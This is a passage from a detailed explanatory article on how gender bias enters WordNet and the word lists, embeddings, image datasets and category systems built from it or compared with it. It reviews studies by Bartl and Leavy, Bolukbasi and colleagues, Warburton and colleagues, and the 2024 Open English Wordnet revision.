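for links up or down the hierarchy. A synset's link to its only hyponym has a length of 1. If the synset gains a second hyponym, both links have a length of 1.5, and with a hundred hyponyms each is 1.99. Sussna then averages the lengths in the two directions and adjusts for depth. As a result, adding "policeman" below "police officer" slightly lengthens the links from "police officer" to all its other hyponyms, including "policewoman". The effect is small for a synset with many hyponyms but could be noticeable for one with few.

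Links between nouns and verbs give programs more paths between words. WordNet connects the valet sense of the noun "man" to the verb "man", as in "Students were manning the booths", and the hypernym of that verb sense is "staff". A program that follows every kind of link can therefore get from a word for a male servant to the verb "staff" in two steps. Infoplease's copy of WordNet 3.0 lists "woman" only as a noun, so there is no corresponding verb.

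St-Onge classified links as up, down or horizontal, which makes it possible to rule out routes that change direction too often. Some restriction of this kind is necessary for measuring gender associations, because otherwise a job can score as male when a verb that can apply to people of any gender links it to a word for a male servant.

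## Gender labels and word lists taken from WordNet

A similarity measure uses WordNet's links every time it compares two words, but many other projects copy gender labels, a list of words or a set of category names from WordNet once and then work from the copy. This can carry a lexicographer's choice into a system whose users never see the original entry. People also correct these copies by hand, so a fault in WordNet doesn't always reach the system.

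Pronoun resolution, working out which noun a word like "she" refers to, was an early reason to want gender labels. A program that has "aunt" labelled as female and "uncle" as male can rule out some of the candidates. WordNet's links to "male" and "female" could supply these labels, but the Princeton data has too few links to help with most nouns. In 2006 the computer scientists Shane Bergsma and Dekang Lin took the labels from ordinary text instead, using the pronouns that appear around each noun.

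Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, object that inferring a word's gender from the pronouns around it confuses what the word means with who does the job. Most nurses are women, so most of the pronouns around "nurse" are female, and a program may label the word itself female. They looked in dictionaries for a word's lexical gender, which is gender as part of its meaning.

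### Counting gendered words in definitions

Bartl and Leavy's program looks up a noun in WordNet, Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com. It reads the first 20 words of the first four definitions in each dictionary and counts words from five pairs: "woman" and "man", "female" and "male", "wife" and "husband", "daughter" and "son", and "mother" and "father". A dictionary's label for the noun is masculine if masculine words outnumber feminine ones, feminine if the reverse is true, and neutral if the counts are equal, including when both are zero. The program then combines the three labels by vote.

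The program first labels words ending in "-man" or "-boy" masculine and words ending in "-woman" or "-girl" feminine, without looking them up. Otherwise it would label "businessman" neutral, because WordNet's gloss is "a person engaged in commercial or industrial business". Bartl and Leavy consider that gloss outdated, because English now has common words for businesswomen and for business people in general. Their rule overrides all of WordNet's neutral "-man" glosses, so the accuracy figures don't show how often those glosses would have caused errors.

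| Source of definitions | Accuracy on 134 chosen nouns | Accuracy on 515 nouns from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 83% | 63% |
| Merriam-Webster | 77% | 82% |
| Dictionary.com | 87% | 61% |
| All three, by vote | 87% | 84% |

The 134 nouns are mostly words with an obvious gender, such as "monk" and "duchess". Bartl and Leavy also used them to choose the program's settings, including the limit of four definitions, so these scores probably overstate its performance a little.

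The Wikipedia nouns were not used for tuning, but they are an unusual sample because Bartl and Leavy kept only nouns that at least one of the dictionaries had labelled as gendered. The test therefore measures false alarms more than missed words. Human judges considered 310 of the 515 nouns neutral, so a program that labelled every noun neutral would score 60 percent. WordNet scored 63 percent, which is barely better. This suggests that WordNet is a poor source of gender labels when used alone.

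Among the chosen nouns, the combined program labelled 11 of the 53 masculine words neutral, but only 4 of the 53 feminine ones, even though the rule about endings had already labelled words like "policeman" correctly. Numbers this small could differ by chance, but they fit the pattern one would expect if dictionaries mention gender more reliably for women than for men. Bartl and Leavy give "pope" as a case where a definition can leave out the gender because readers are supposed to know it. The program gets "widow" wrong because WordNet's definition mentions both a woman and her husband, and the two cancel out.

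### Why "crew" came out masculine

WordNet's first definition of "crew" is "the men and women who man a vehicle", with ships and aircraft as examples. Its fourth is "the team of men manning a racing shell" (a rowing boat). Together, the two definitions mention men twice and women once, so "crew" is labelled masculine. Bartl and Leavy point out that anyone can row and the fourth definition could have used "people".

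That would be a better definition, but it might not change the label, because the first definition also contains the verb "man". Bartl and Leavy don't describe any check for part of speech. If the program doesn't make one, it finds two masculine words and one feminine word before it reaches the definition about the rowing boat, and "crew" would stay masculine even after the correction.

The mistake therefore has three possible sources. A lexicographer described a rowing crew as men, English has a verb "man" that applies to everybody, and the program may treat that verb as a mention of males. Only the rowing definition is a male default in WordNet. The program doesn't read WordNet's links, so they don't affect the label.

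Dictionary definitions didn't solve the problem with "nurse" either. The combined program labelled it feminine, the error Bartl and Leavy had expected from text-based methods. A definition that mentions women because most nurses are women has the same effect as many sentences containing "she".

The program also gives each word one label, even when only some of its senses are gendered. "Colt" can mean a young male horse or a brand of pistol, and "master" can mean a man who runs a household or anyone with great skill. Bartl and Leavy planned to add a step that identifies the sense before assigning a label. WordNet would suit this step because it already gives each sense its own gloss.

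### A list for removing bias

The best-known word list with roots in WordNet comes from Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They studied word embeddings, which store each word as a list of numbers, or vector. The vectors, derived from Google News articles, completed "man is to king as woman is to …" with "queen", but also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker".

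Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the second kind of association and keep the first. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found the single direction *g* that best accounted for the differences. They then removed that direction from the vector *w* of every neutral word and scaled the result back to length 1:

*w*′ = (*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*) / |*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*|

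This removes the lean towards women from "nurse", but it would also remove part of the meaning of "queen". The method therefore needs a list of words to leave alone, which was compiled using WordNet.

They started with 26,377 common words and phrases and looked up each one's most frequent sense in WordNet. If the definition contained any of 14 words, such as "female", "man" or "husband", the word became a candidate. They then checked the candidates by hand, since the search also picked up words like "mating", which WordNet defines as pairing a male and a female. When in doubt, they called a word neutral. They removed "vest", which WordNet defines as a men's undergarment, because people of any gender can wear one. This left 218 words.

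The list only partly follows WordNet. It includes "actress", "waitress", "hostess" and "heroine" but not "actor", "waiter", "host" or "hero". The procedure would therefore move "actor" to the midpoint between the sexes and leave "actress" on the female side, much as the Princeton data made "actress" a special case of a neutral "actor". "Policeman" is also missing, which fits its neutral gloss. But the list includes "businessman", whose gloss contains none of the 14 words, and "he" and "she", although WordNet doesn't cover pronouns. At least some of the 218 words must therefore have come from somewhere else.

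"Deer" and "lion" are also on the list of gender-specific words. WordNet's definitions of these words mention the male's antlers and the male's mane, which would explain why the search found them, but not why they remained on the list after the check by hand.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on the 218 examples to cover the full embedding of three million words and phrases, which brought the total to 6,449 gender-specific words. They report an accuracy of well over 99 percent, which means little because calling all 26,377 words neutral would also be right more than 99 percent of the time. Their F-score, which accounts for both missed words and false alarms, was only 0.63 out of 1. Small decisions about the original list could therefore have affected many of the classifier's labels.

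After the procedure, the share of the top 150 analogies that crowd workers judged stereotypical fell from 19 percent to 6 percent. This is evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the WordNet search contributed, because Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't compare their list with one from another source.

### Words for people, men and women

Bailey and colleagues made less use of WordNet in their 2022 study, which found that the concept of a person in English web text favours men. They needed lists of words for people, for men and for women. They wrote the first list themselves and took a starting set for the other two from LIWC, a text-analysis program with its own dictionaries. After dropping narrow terms such as "aunt", they looked up each remaining word in WordNet and added synonyms and closely related words.

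Six coders who didn't know the hypothesis rated from 1 to 9 how well each word fitted its list. No word fell below the midpoint, so the researchers kept them all. The coders suggested three more words, and the researchers added seven to fill gaps, such as "schoolgirls" to match "schoolboys". The final lists had 30 words for people, 36 for men and 38 for women.

All six lemmas in WordNet's synset for "person" are on the list for people, including the rather literary "mortal" and "soul". The list omits "man", although WordNet lists it as a synonym of "human", and "mankind", which shares a synset with "humanity". The researchers were right not to include every WordNet synonym, since a list for people that contained "man" would have been closer to the words for men by construction.

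The similarities themselves came from text. Bailey and colleagues used vectors that the program fastText had learned from more than 630 billion words of web pages. They measured how close two vectors *a* and *b* were by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each of the 30 words for people had an average similarity to the words for men and another to the words for women. Across the 30 words, the means were 0.16 for men and 0.14 for women. The gap is small on this scale, but the words for people also differed little from one another, so it amounts to about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.47). For comparison, the researchers cite an effect of 1.24 for the stereotype that links science with men and the arts with women.

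The next comparison replaced the words for people with words that describe people. Traits such as "extroverted" were closer to the words for men, with a *d* of 0.29 for a list of 538 traits and 0.19 for another list of 178. Verbs for what people do were also closer to the words for men, with a *d* of 0.26. These gaps are smaller than those for the words for people, as one would expect from words with more varied meanings.

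Words for women were closer to traits that raters considered typical of women, such as "gullible", than to traits considered typical of men, such as "candid". Words for men were about equally close to both. This resembles a database in which the female entry is the special case, although the difference for women only just reached significance on the two lists of traits (*p* = 0.039 and 0.049). It was much clearer for verbs.

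### Does the result depend on generic "he" and "man"?

The list for men included the masculine generics "he" and "man". Because these words sometimes mean "person", they appear in the same contexts as "person", which could have produced the whole effect.

The *Supplementary online materials* to the study report a test of this. The researchers removed "he", "him", "his", "himself", "hes", "man" and "man's", along with the seven matching words for women. The means were then 0.15 and 0.14, with a *d* of 0.43, so the result was almost unchanged. It also held in a second set of vectors, made with the program GloVe, where the means were 0.17 and 0.13 and *d* was 0.76.

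The list for men still included "men" and "guys", which both have generic uses, as in "all men are mortal" and "you guys". Another check removed each word in turn and found similar results each time, but it can't rule out that the two matter together. By a rough calculation, with 29 words left on the list, "men" and "guys" could account for the whole remaining gap only if their average similarity to the words for people were between 0.35 and 0.4, more than twice the list's average. Two such common words might score that high, but "women" and "gals" would also have to be removed from the other list, which would probably lower the average for women too. Generic uses of "men" and "guys" may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

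A bigger limitation is that removing "he" from the word list doesn't remove it from the web text behind the vectors. The vector for "person" still comes from sentences in which writers used "a person" and then "he". The check shows that the result doesn't depend on a few words on the list, but not that English would have the same bias without masculine generics. Bailey and colleagues allow that such words may make the bias stronger.

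The GloVe vectors were trained on the same collection of web pages, so they checked only whether the results depended on the algorithm. A separate test on biomedical writing gave similar results. Words for men were not significantly more common than words for women in the web pages, so a simple surplus of text about men is an unlikely explanation. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence about written English but hardly any evidence about WordNet, because the researchers could have lengthened their word lists with any good thesaurus.

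### Three lists, three answers

Researchers still build gender word lists, but they don't have to start from WordNet. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) looked for the parts of language models that respond to masculine, feminine and neutral wording. They took their terms from a public collection of inclusive language on GitHub and used GPT-4o to write example sentences with them. They then scored the models' output by counting words from their own lists.

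The same word can have a different gender from one study to the next:

| Word | Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016 | Bartl and Leavy, 2022 | You and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "actor" | not on the gendered list | left out because people use it for both sexes | masculine |
| "waiter" | not on the gendered list | masculine | masculine |
| "policeman" | not on the gendered list | masculine | masculine |
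| "businessman" | gendered | masculine | masculine |
| "menopause" | gendered | neutral | not listed |

Bartl and Leavy label "menopause" neutral because someone who goes through menopause may not identify as a woman, so the disagreement over that label is more about people than about words. The disagreement over "policeman" is about English usage. Someone compiling a list in 2026 can label it masculine without much risk, because "police officer" is now the general term.

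"Actor" is a harder case because it can be neutral. You and colleagues know this, and they required a pronoun in every example sentence to make clear whether it is. But their scoring list counts every "actor" as a masculine term, even if a model has changed "actress" to "actor" and "she" to "they", as many editors would recommend. A list made without WordNet can therefore label a word the opposite way from WordNet and still be wrong about a particular sentence.

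### Photographs filed under synsets

WordNet also supplied the category names for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used to train and test image recognition since 2009. Each category is a noun synset, so ImageNet can't give different photographs to "policeman" and "police officer", which share a synset.

The lemmas can still affect which photographs end up in a category. If the people who build a collection search the web for each lemma, "policeman" will probably bring in more pictures of men than "police officer" would, and all of them go into the same category. A program trained on that category would then learn to associate police officers with men, although the gloss is neutral. But a surplus of men could also come from the photographs available online or from the search engine's ranking. Comparing the results for each lemma separately could distinguish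 these causes, which a count of men and women in the finished category can't do.

### Vectors for senses

Sense embeddings are tied to WordNet much more closely, because they have a separate vector for each WordNet sense. Ordinary embeddings have one vector for each word, so "nurse" the person and "nurse" the verb share a vector.

Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, tested two sets of sense embeddings, LMMS and ARES. They chose six words that name both a job and an activity: "engineer", "carpenter", "guide", "mentor", "judge" and "nurse". In LMMS, the noun senses all leaned male except "nurse", which leaned strongly female, and the verb senses leaned less. The overall bias score was 0.39 for the nouns and 0.26 for the verbs, but 0.34 for both when each word's senses were averaged into one vector. WordNet's division into senses therefore helped show that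 the stereotype here belongs more to the person than to the activity.

They claim more broadly that sense vectors can contain bias that word vectors don't show. The results on gender conflict. In a test of whether vectors link mathematics with men and art with women, the effect in LMMS was 1.52 for word vectors and 1.83 for sense vectors. In a test based on the associations people give to words, word vectors matched human gender bias more closely, with a correlation of 0.53 against 0.41 for sense vectors.

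How Zhou and colleagues handle word senses may explain some of the rise. The best-match rule they use favours words with many senses, while the word vectors are averages, which tend to smooth out extremes.

It is also unclear how much of the bias in these vectors comes from WordNet. LMMS passes vectors along WordNet's structure to cover senses without examples in text, so its vectors reflect both how words are used and where WordNet places them. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a version without that step.

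They also tested SenseBERT, a version of the language model BERT trained additionally to predict WordNet's broad categories. On the job nouns, the smaller SenseBERT preferred the stereotypical sentence in about 64 percent of pairs, compared with about 60 percent for the smaller BERT. The larger versions of the two models scored the same. WordNet puts "man" and "woman" in the same broad category, noun.person, so learning the categories seems unlikely to teach a model to tell men's jobs from women's.

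### Shaped like a hierarchy, learned from text

*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Hyperbolic Word Embeddings* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2021) studies word vectors trained on 1.4 billion words of English Wikipedia. WordNet's links had no part in the training, so the results are not evidence about WordNet. They are easy to misread that way because hyperbolic vectors are good at representing hierarchies like WordNet's. Hyperbolic space curves so that there is more and more room towards the edge, and a tree needs more room as it branches.

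The hyperbolic vectors contained the usual stereotypes, such as "man" to "doctor" and "woman" to "nurse". Kumar and colleagues compared them with ordinary vectors trained on the same text. In a test of how strongly the vectors associate men with careers and women with family, the effect was 0.89 in hyperbolic space and 0.74 in ordinary space. They suggest that the curvature may be the reason. In another test, though, the hyperbolic vectors yielded a stereotypical analogy only 7 percent of the time, compared with nearly 15 percent for the ordinary ones. Because both sets of vectors were trained on the same text, lexicographers' decisions about where to place words such as "policeman" can't explain these differences.

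### Learning from links alone

To find out whether a hierarchy passes on a gender bias, researchers would have to train vectors only on its links. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues did this with two other databases, Wikidata and Freebase, in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*. These databases consist of linked facts, for instance that a certain person's profession is banker.

Fisher and colleagues moved the vector for each person slightly, to raise the model's score for male and lower its score for female. Then they checked which professions had become more likely. In Wikidata, "banker" and "engineer" rose, while "nurse" and "homekeeper" rose when they moved the vectors the other way. The scores didn't just follow the number of men and women in each job. Only about 1 percent of the priests were women, compared with 4 percent of the bankers, yet "banker" had the higher male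 score. Vectors learned from links alone, without any English text, can therefore encode gender.

WordNet's links may not have the same effect. Wikidata records the gender and profession of thousands of real people, so the model can learn who has done which job. WordNet's links mostly connect one class with another. They show that a nurse is a kind of person, but not how many nurses are women. Fisher and colleagues didn't test WordNet, and neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues trained vectors on its links alone.

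In such a test, a program would learn a separate vector for each synset that contains "man", and the researchers would have to choose which of them to compare with "woman". They would also have to leave out the named individuals, because the surplus of famous men could affect the vectors for their professions. If "soldier" were still closer to the adult-male sense of "man" than to the adult-female sense of "woman", neither web text nor the extra meanings of "man" would easily explain the result, and the researchers could look for the cause in the links themselves.

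## Whether hand-built categories copy usage or exaggerate it

WordNet's lexicographers may have added no bias of their own to entries such as "policeman". If writers used the word for any officer, and most officers were men, an accurate record of English would look much like WordNet. Under this explanation, a category system may reflect either how people write or how many men and women do each job, and the two can differ.

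Nobody appears to have tested either version on WordNet, but Warburton, Kemp and Frermann tested both on two other hand-built systems in *Scientists & Women Scientists* (2025). The first is the Library of Congress Subject Headings, a list of topics that librarians assign to books. Specialists at the library review every change to it. The second is Wikipedia's categories, which group related articles and which anyone can edit.

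### Headings for women only

Warburton and colleagues searched both systems for categories containing "men", "male", "women" or "female", and dropped any that named both sexes. This left 2,668 library headings and about 15,950 Wikipedia categories. They then looked for pairs that differed only in the gendered word, such as "Women scientists" and "Male scientists", and counted unpaired categories as female-only or male-only.

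The library headings were overwhelmingly female-only, both overall and among the 301 headings about jobs and the 205 about nationalities and ethnic groups. Wikipedia also had more female-only than male-only categories overall and for jobs, but more of its categories had a counterpart for the other gender, including nearly all of the 224 for nationalities and ethnic groups. *Assessing Gender Bias in Wikipedia* (Falenska and Çetinoğlu, 2021) found a counterpart for only half of the Wikipedia article titles that mention a gender.

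### The comparison with books

To test whether the categories simply follow usage, Warburton and colleagues took two- and three-word phrases from Google's counts of word use in millions of books, for the years 2010 to 2019. For each of 17,642 pairs of phrases, such as "Australian women" and "Australian men", they calculated the female share of uses. They called a pair balanced if this share was between 40 and 60 percent and otherwise put it with the female-only or male-only categories.

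They compared the systems with a regression for ordered outcomes, here male-only, paired and female-only. The paper describes the results as "times more likely", but the numbers make sense only as logarithms of odds ratios. Wikipedia's overall figure, for example, is 0.63, and the paper takes it to mean that Wikipedia has more female-only categories than the books do. An odds ratio below 1 would mean fewer. Converted, the estimates are:

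| Odds of a more female class, compared with books | Overall | Jobs | Nationalities and ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library headings | 7.8 times | about 3.5 times | 3.0 times |
| Wikipedia | 1.9 times | no clear difference | about one sixtieth |

Two of the printed intervals for jobs don't match their estimates. The library's estimate is 1.24, with a 95 percent interval from −0.58 to 0.17, and Wikipedia's is 0.21, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.66. The intervals are probably swapped, since the midpoint of the second is 1.24. The midpoint of the first is −0.21, so the Wikipedia estimate may also be missing a minus sign. The conclusion doesn't change, because with the intervals swapped, Wikipedia's includes zero and the library's does not.

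The choice of 40 and 60 percent matters more. Warburton and colleagues repeated the comparison with narrower limits that gave the books the same proportion of balanced pairs as the library. The library's odds were then 4.9 times as high overall and 2.1 times as high for jobs, but the difference for nationalities and ethnic groups was no longer significant. The library therefore seems to exaggerate usage for jobs but may only copy it for nationalities and ethnic groups.

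Even the result for jobs may be somewhat too large. Warburton and colleagues dropped a pair if either phrase occurred fewer than 100 times. If books mentioned women in some job 2,000 times and men in it 60 times, the pair would be dropped, although a librarian following usage would have good reason to create a heading for the women alone. The books are therefore probably more lopsided than the 17,642 pairs suggest.

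Phrases inside books may also be the wrong thing to compare with library headings. The Library of Congress requires "literary warrant" for a new heading, meaning evidence of literature on the topic. A more direct check would be to count books about women engineers and books about male engineers. An earlier study, *Quantifying Bias in Hierarchical Category Systems* (Warburton, Kemp and colleagues, 2024), made this kind of check for Western and non-Western topics, using 3.3 million books in Ohio's academic libraries. It found that neither the larger number of Western books nor borrowing fully explained why library classifications divide Western topics so finely. Nobody seems to have done the same for headings about women and men.

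### Why nationalities make a good test

A catalogue might have a heading for women engineers but not for male engineers because few engineers are women. But there are almost as many Canadian men as Canadian women, so the numbers can't explain why a catalogue would have "Canadian women" but not "Canadian men". Warburton and colleagues conclude that the library headings treat men as the default people, so only women need a label.

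This rules out the make-up of the group as an explanation, but usage could still be one. Books also mention women and men of a given nationality unequally, and under the narrower limits the library was not significantly more lopsided than the books. The male default may therefore have been in the writing before librarians created the headings.

Wikipedia is the better evidence that a category system doesn't have to copy usage. To make the books look as balanced as Wikipedia's nationality categories, Warburton and colleagues had to count every pair with a female share between 17 and 87 percent as balanced. Wikipedia's editors evidently created men's and women's categories together even where writers mention one sex far more than the other.

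### What people believe about a job

For jobs, Warburton and colleagues expected the gender make-up of the occupation to affect who gets the label, with men getting it in jobs like nursing and women getting it elsewhere. They compared a version of this idea based on the actual share of women in each job with one based on the perceived share. The actual share came from American workforce data, and the perceived share came from a 2014 study in which Misersky and colleagues asked people to estimate how many members of each occupation were women.

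They scored three models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for complexity. Lower is better, and these scores show how far each model is from the best one in its column:

| Model | Library headings (57 jobs) | Wikipedia (37 jobs) | Books (89 jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the share of women | 7.92 | 4.51 | 0 |
| Uses the actual share | 5.85 | 6.68 | 1.95 |
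| Uses the perceived share | 0 | 0 | 3.45 |

In both category systems, perceived share predicted the categories best. A BIC difference of *d* favours the better model by a factor of roughly *e*^(*d*/2), so the library data favour perceived over actual shares by about 19 to 1. Warburton and colleagues call the evidence positive but not strong, which seems right for samples of 57 and 37 jobs.

Neither share helped predict the phrases used in books. Beliefs about a job predicted the headings but not the phrases, which would be odd if cataloguers only copied phrases from books. This suggests that the people who create categories bring in their own idea of who does the work, though the three columns cover different sets of jobs.

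Other research on usage also counts against a simple link to the workforce. In *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) counted how often writers on Reddit and Wikipedia put a word like "male" or "female" in front of 37 job nouns. These gender mentions had almost no correlation with how far a job's workforce leaned towards one gender (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). That is unexpected if people mention gender when it is surprising, as in "female carpenter", just as they mention a banana's colour when it is blue. Reddit users used both "male" and "female" more often for jobs with more women, with a correlation of about 0.5, but this effect was weak on Wikipedia.

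Ju and colleagues also noticed that most of the Reddit comments they read about the gender of people in mostly female jobs were derogatory or sexually explicit. Few librarians would want a catalogue that copied this usage, even though it would be accurate in a sense.

"Usage" also depends on which texts one reads. *The Influence of the Corpus on the Representation of Gender Stereotypes* (Müller-Spitzer and Rüdiger, 2022) compared the words that occur near "Mann" (man) and "Frau" (woman) in German newspapers, magazines and novels. Men were described as armed, masked and previously convicted in newspapers, as gaunt or stocky in novels, and as attractive or married in magazines. Only the magazines had "self-confident" and "independent" among the typical adjectives for women. Lexicographers could base a dictionary on any of the three and claim that it reflects the language. The same claim about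 WordNet would have to rest on texts like the Brown Corpus of the early 1960s, which its annotators used, and not on the books of the 2010s.

### Thirty years of headings

Between 1990 and 2019 the Library of Congress added 1,960 gendered headings, almost three quarters of the 2,668 in the study, but the proportions of female-only, male-only and paired headings hardly changed. The new headings must therefore have been about as lopsided as the old ones. The phrases for jobs and nationalities in books showed no clear trend either.

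In 2004, all of Wikipedia's gendered categories for nationalities and ethnic groups were female-only. The proportion with male counterparts rose sharply in 2012, and by 2019 the categories were fairly balanced. Usage in the books stayed the same, so Wikipedia's editors can't have been following a change in usage. Warburton and colleagues suggest that published criticism and volunteer groups may have helped, and that Wikipedia could change quickly because its editors don't need approval for a new category. This is plausible, but with only two systems to compare, it's hard to know which difference mattered.

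According to The Signpost (2020), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, the press reported in April 2013 that editors had begun moving women out of the category "American novelists". The rise in paired categories came earlier, so these reports can't have started it. Once the women have been moved, "American novelists" contains only men, despite its neutral name. Counting pairs can miss this problem, because adding a category for male novelists would make the count look balanced even if nobody put the women back in the general category.

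### What applies to WordNet

WordNet doesn't follow the proportions of things in the world. Warburton and colleagues (2024) compared domestic and wild mammals in WordNet 3.0. Domestic animals are less than 1 percent of mammal species, but WordNet has 398 synsets for them and 344 for wild ones. On average, a domestic species has 20 synsets below it, compared with 0.13 for a wild species. WordNet is detailed where people take an interest, so there is little reason to expect its job titles to match the workforce. These counts are still consistent with WordNet copying usage, because English speakers talk about breeds of dog far more than about kinds of shrew.

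Some of WordNet's entries also resemble the library's pattern of labeling only the women. "Policewoman" was a special case of "policeman" in the Princeton data, just as "Women scientists" is a special case of "Scientists" in the library's categories.

These results have no equivalent of the other half of the problem in WordNet, the use of a male word for the whole category. Warburton and colleagues left out categories with the word "man", partly because it often means people in general, as in "Fall of man". They also left out words like "actress", whose form shows the gender. WordNet marks gender mostly through words of these two kinds.

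Applying their sorting to WordNet unchanged would therefore be misleading. Most of WordNet's "-man" titles have neutral glosses, so they apply to everyone in the job. But the sorting would make WordNet seem to single out men, because so many "-man" titles have no "-woman" form.

### A matching test

A test for WordNet would have to establish how writers use the "-man" titles. References to women are more informative than a total count of "policeman", which can't show whether writers mean a male officer or any officer. A neutral gloss for "chairman" copies usage if writers call a woman who chairs a meeting a "chairman" most of the time. But if they almost never call a woman a "fisherman", a neutral gloss for that word is broader than usage.

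Annotators could read sentences about women and mixed groups in each job and record the share that use the "-man" title. Some exaggeration is unavoidable in any system of categories. A gloss has to be either neutral or male, so even a careful lexicographer would give a title with a 70 percent share a neutral gloss that records no exceptions. If WordNet's glosses become neutral at a share of around half, its lexicographers were rounding. They extended the male word further than English did if the glosses are neutral even for titles that writers hardly ever use for women.

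The sentences should come from the years before WordNet 3.0 appeared in 2006. The test should count synsets instead of lemmas and exclude any synset that contains a neutral word like "police officer", because that word would have forced a neutral gloss. A comparison with another dictionary would help, since a difference between two dictionaries of the same English is unlikely to come from usage alone. The annotation could follow Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025), who studied in *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch* how German newspapers and magazines use masculine nouns for mixed groups and unspecified people, and how this differs from word to word.

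In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) scored how male or female 3,495 WordNet categories of people were in Google Images and, where they could, in news text. They also asked 2,500 people which gender they associated with the categories, and matched 685 occupations to American workforce data. Guilbeault has published the data on GitHub, so anyone could combine them with the genders that McCrae and colleagues assigned to WordNet's role words, and compare actual and perceived shares of women for far more than 57 jobs.

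These scores come from the pictures and words that appear with a category, not from WordNet's glosses or links. They would show whether "fisherman" appears mostly alongside men, but not whether writers use it for women. The test would still need annotated sentences for that.

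## How Open English Wordnet was revised

The editors of Open English Wordnet changed its gendered entries without first testing how closely the old entries matched usage. In the edition of 1 November 2024, many titles ending in "-man" apply only to men and are grouped with a title for women under a neutral title. McCrae and colleagues described the changes at the Global Wordnet Conference in Pavia in January 2025.

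Some of the work began a year earlier. *Recent Releases of english-wordnet*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's release notes, shows that the 2023 edition dropped "woman" as a synonym of "cleaning woman" and set a method for handling masculine and feminine forms. The gender changes in both editions came from the account of one editor, John McCrae.

### The search for gendered words

McCrae and colleagues first took a Wiktionary list of English words for female people and looked them up in the database. The list included words that a search for common endings would miss, such as "bride" and "ladette". They then searched by ending and checked the results by hand.

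The Wiktionary list covered only words for women, so a male word without an ending that marked it as male could appear in the first phase only as the counterpart of a female word. McCrae and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed words that are neither in Wiktionary nor formed in a typical way.

The repair depended on which of the four filing patterns a word showed. "Actress" needed only a second hypernym, "woman", but other words needed new synsets. To decide whether a missing counterpart such as "trophy husband" deserved an entry, the editors relied on other dictionaries, their own intuition as native speakers and the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts. The new synsets break down as follows:

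| Type of addition | From the Wiktionary list | From the search by ending |
|---|---|---|
| Male synset split from a neutral one | 13 | 13 |
| Female synset split from a neutral one | 0 | 5 |
| Male and female synsets, both from a neutral one | 17 | 209 |
| Male counterpart of a female word | 26 | 0 |
| Female counterpart of a male word | 0 | 34 |

McCrae and colleagues report a total of 317 new synsets, which matches the sum of these numbers. They also changed the definitions or links of more than 400 other synsets.

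### More than 317?

The revision probably added more synsets than that. It moved "alumnus" and "alumna" out of the synset for "graduate" and into separate synsets, so each case in the third row should produce two new synsets. But 17 and 209 are odd, which suggests that the table counts each pair once. Counting both members would bring the total to 543.

The revision added 278 male synsets if each pair in the table counts as two synsets, but only about 165 if the table already counts single synsets. Two other figures support the higher number. Of the 1,186 gendered role synsets in the 2024 edition, 633 have a counterpart in Princeton WordNet 3.1, so the other 553 are later additions. The current entry for *man* in Open English Wordnet also has about 265 direct hyponyms whose identifiers begin with 8, like those of the new synsets for "policeman" and "alumnus".

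The README of Open English Wordnet lists 120,135 synsets for 2023 and 120,630 for 2024. The net increase of 495 doesn't show how many synsets were added, because the editors also merged and deleted some entries that year.

McCrae and colleagues report that the number of gendered role words rose from 248 to 1,186. Most of the increase comes from 553 new synsets. The rest, nearly 400, were already in the Princeton data but lacked a correct link to a gender. Their number is a better measure of how much the editors repaired than the total increase.

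### "Serviceman" before and after

The synset for members of the armed forces shows the procedure at work. DanNet still displays the old version, which has the example sentence "two men stood sentry duty". The current entries for "man" and for "woman" in Open English Wordnet contain its replacements:

| | Old synset | New synset for men | New synset for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmas | "serviceman", "military man", "man", "military personnel" | "man", "serviceman", "military man" | "woman", "servicewoman", "military woman" |
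| Start of the gloss | "someone who serves" | "a man who serves" | "a woman who serves" |

The old synset keeps its number and serves as the neutral category. The new synset for men includes all of the old one's four lemmas except "military personnel". It has two hypernyms, the neutral category and the adult-male sense of "man", so a program can now find the gender without reading the gloss.

The word "man" may have moved in a second step. An apparently older copy of the new synset at DanNet lists only "military man" and "serviceman".

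The split left at least one problem unresolved. "Serviceman" could once mean anyone in uniform and now means a man, but it is still the antonym of "civilian", which is gender-neutral. Moving the antonym link to a neutral word such as "military personnel" would fix this.

Other entries may need attention because their glosses use "serviceman". In the Princeton data that HyperDic reproduces, a sailor is "a serviceman in the navy" and an artilleryman is "a serviceman in the artillery". These definitions covered women only as long as "serviceman" did, so any that the editors left unchanged now define sailors or artillerymen as men.

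### Choosing a pronoun

The editors also had to replace the 181 male pronouns that referred to people of any gender. McCrae and colleagues considered five policies:

| Policy | Main objection |
|---|---|
| "he" for everyone | It doesn't reflect modern usage |
| "he or she" | It is wordy, puts the man first and leaves out non-binary people |
| "(s)he" | It works only as the subject of a verb and shares most of the faults of "he or she" |
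| "he" in some glosses and "she" in others | Readers of a single entry can't see the balance |
| singular "they" | Some style guides reject it |

They also disliked putting the woman first. They call "her or his" unnatural and no less biased, and they report that the American corpus has 472 examples of it and 17,285 of "his or her". But the habit of naming men first could itself be a male default, so the count is better evidence that "her or his" is unnatural than that it is no less biased.

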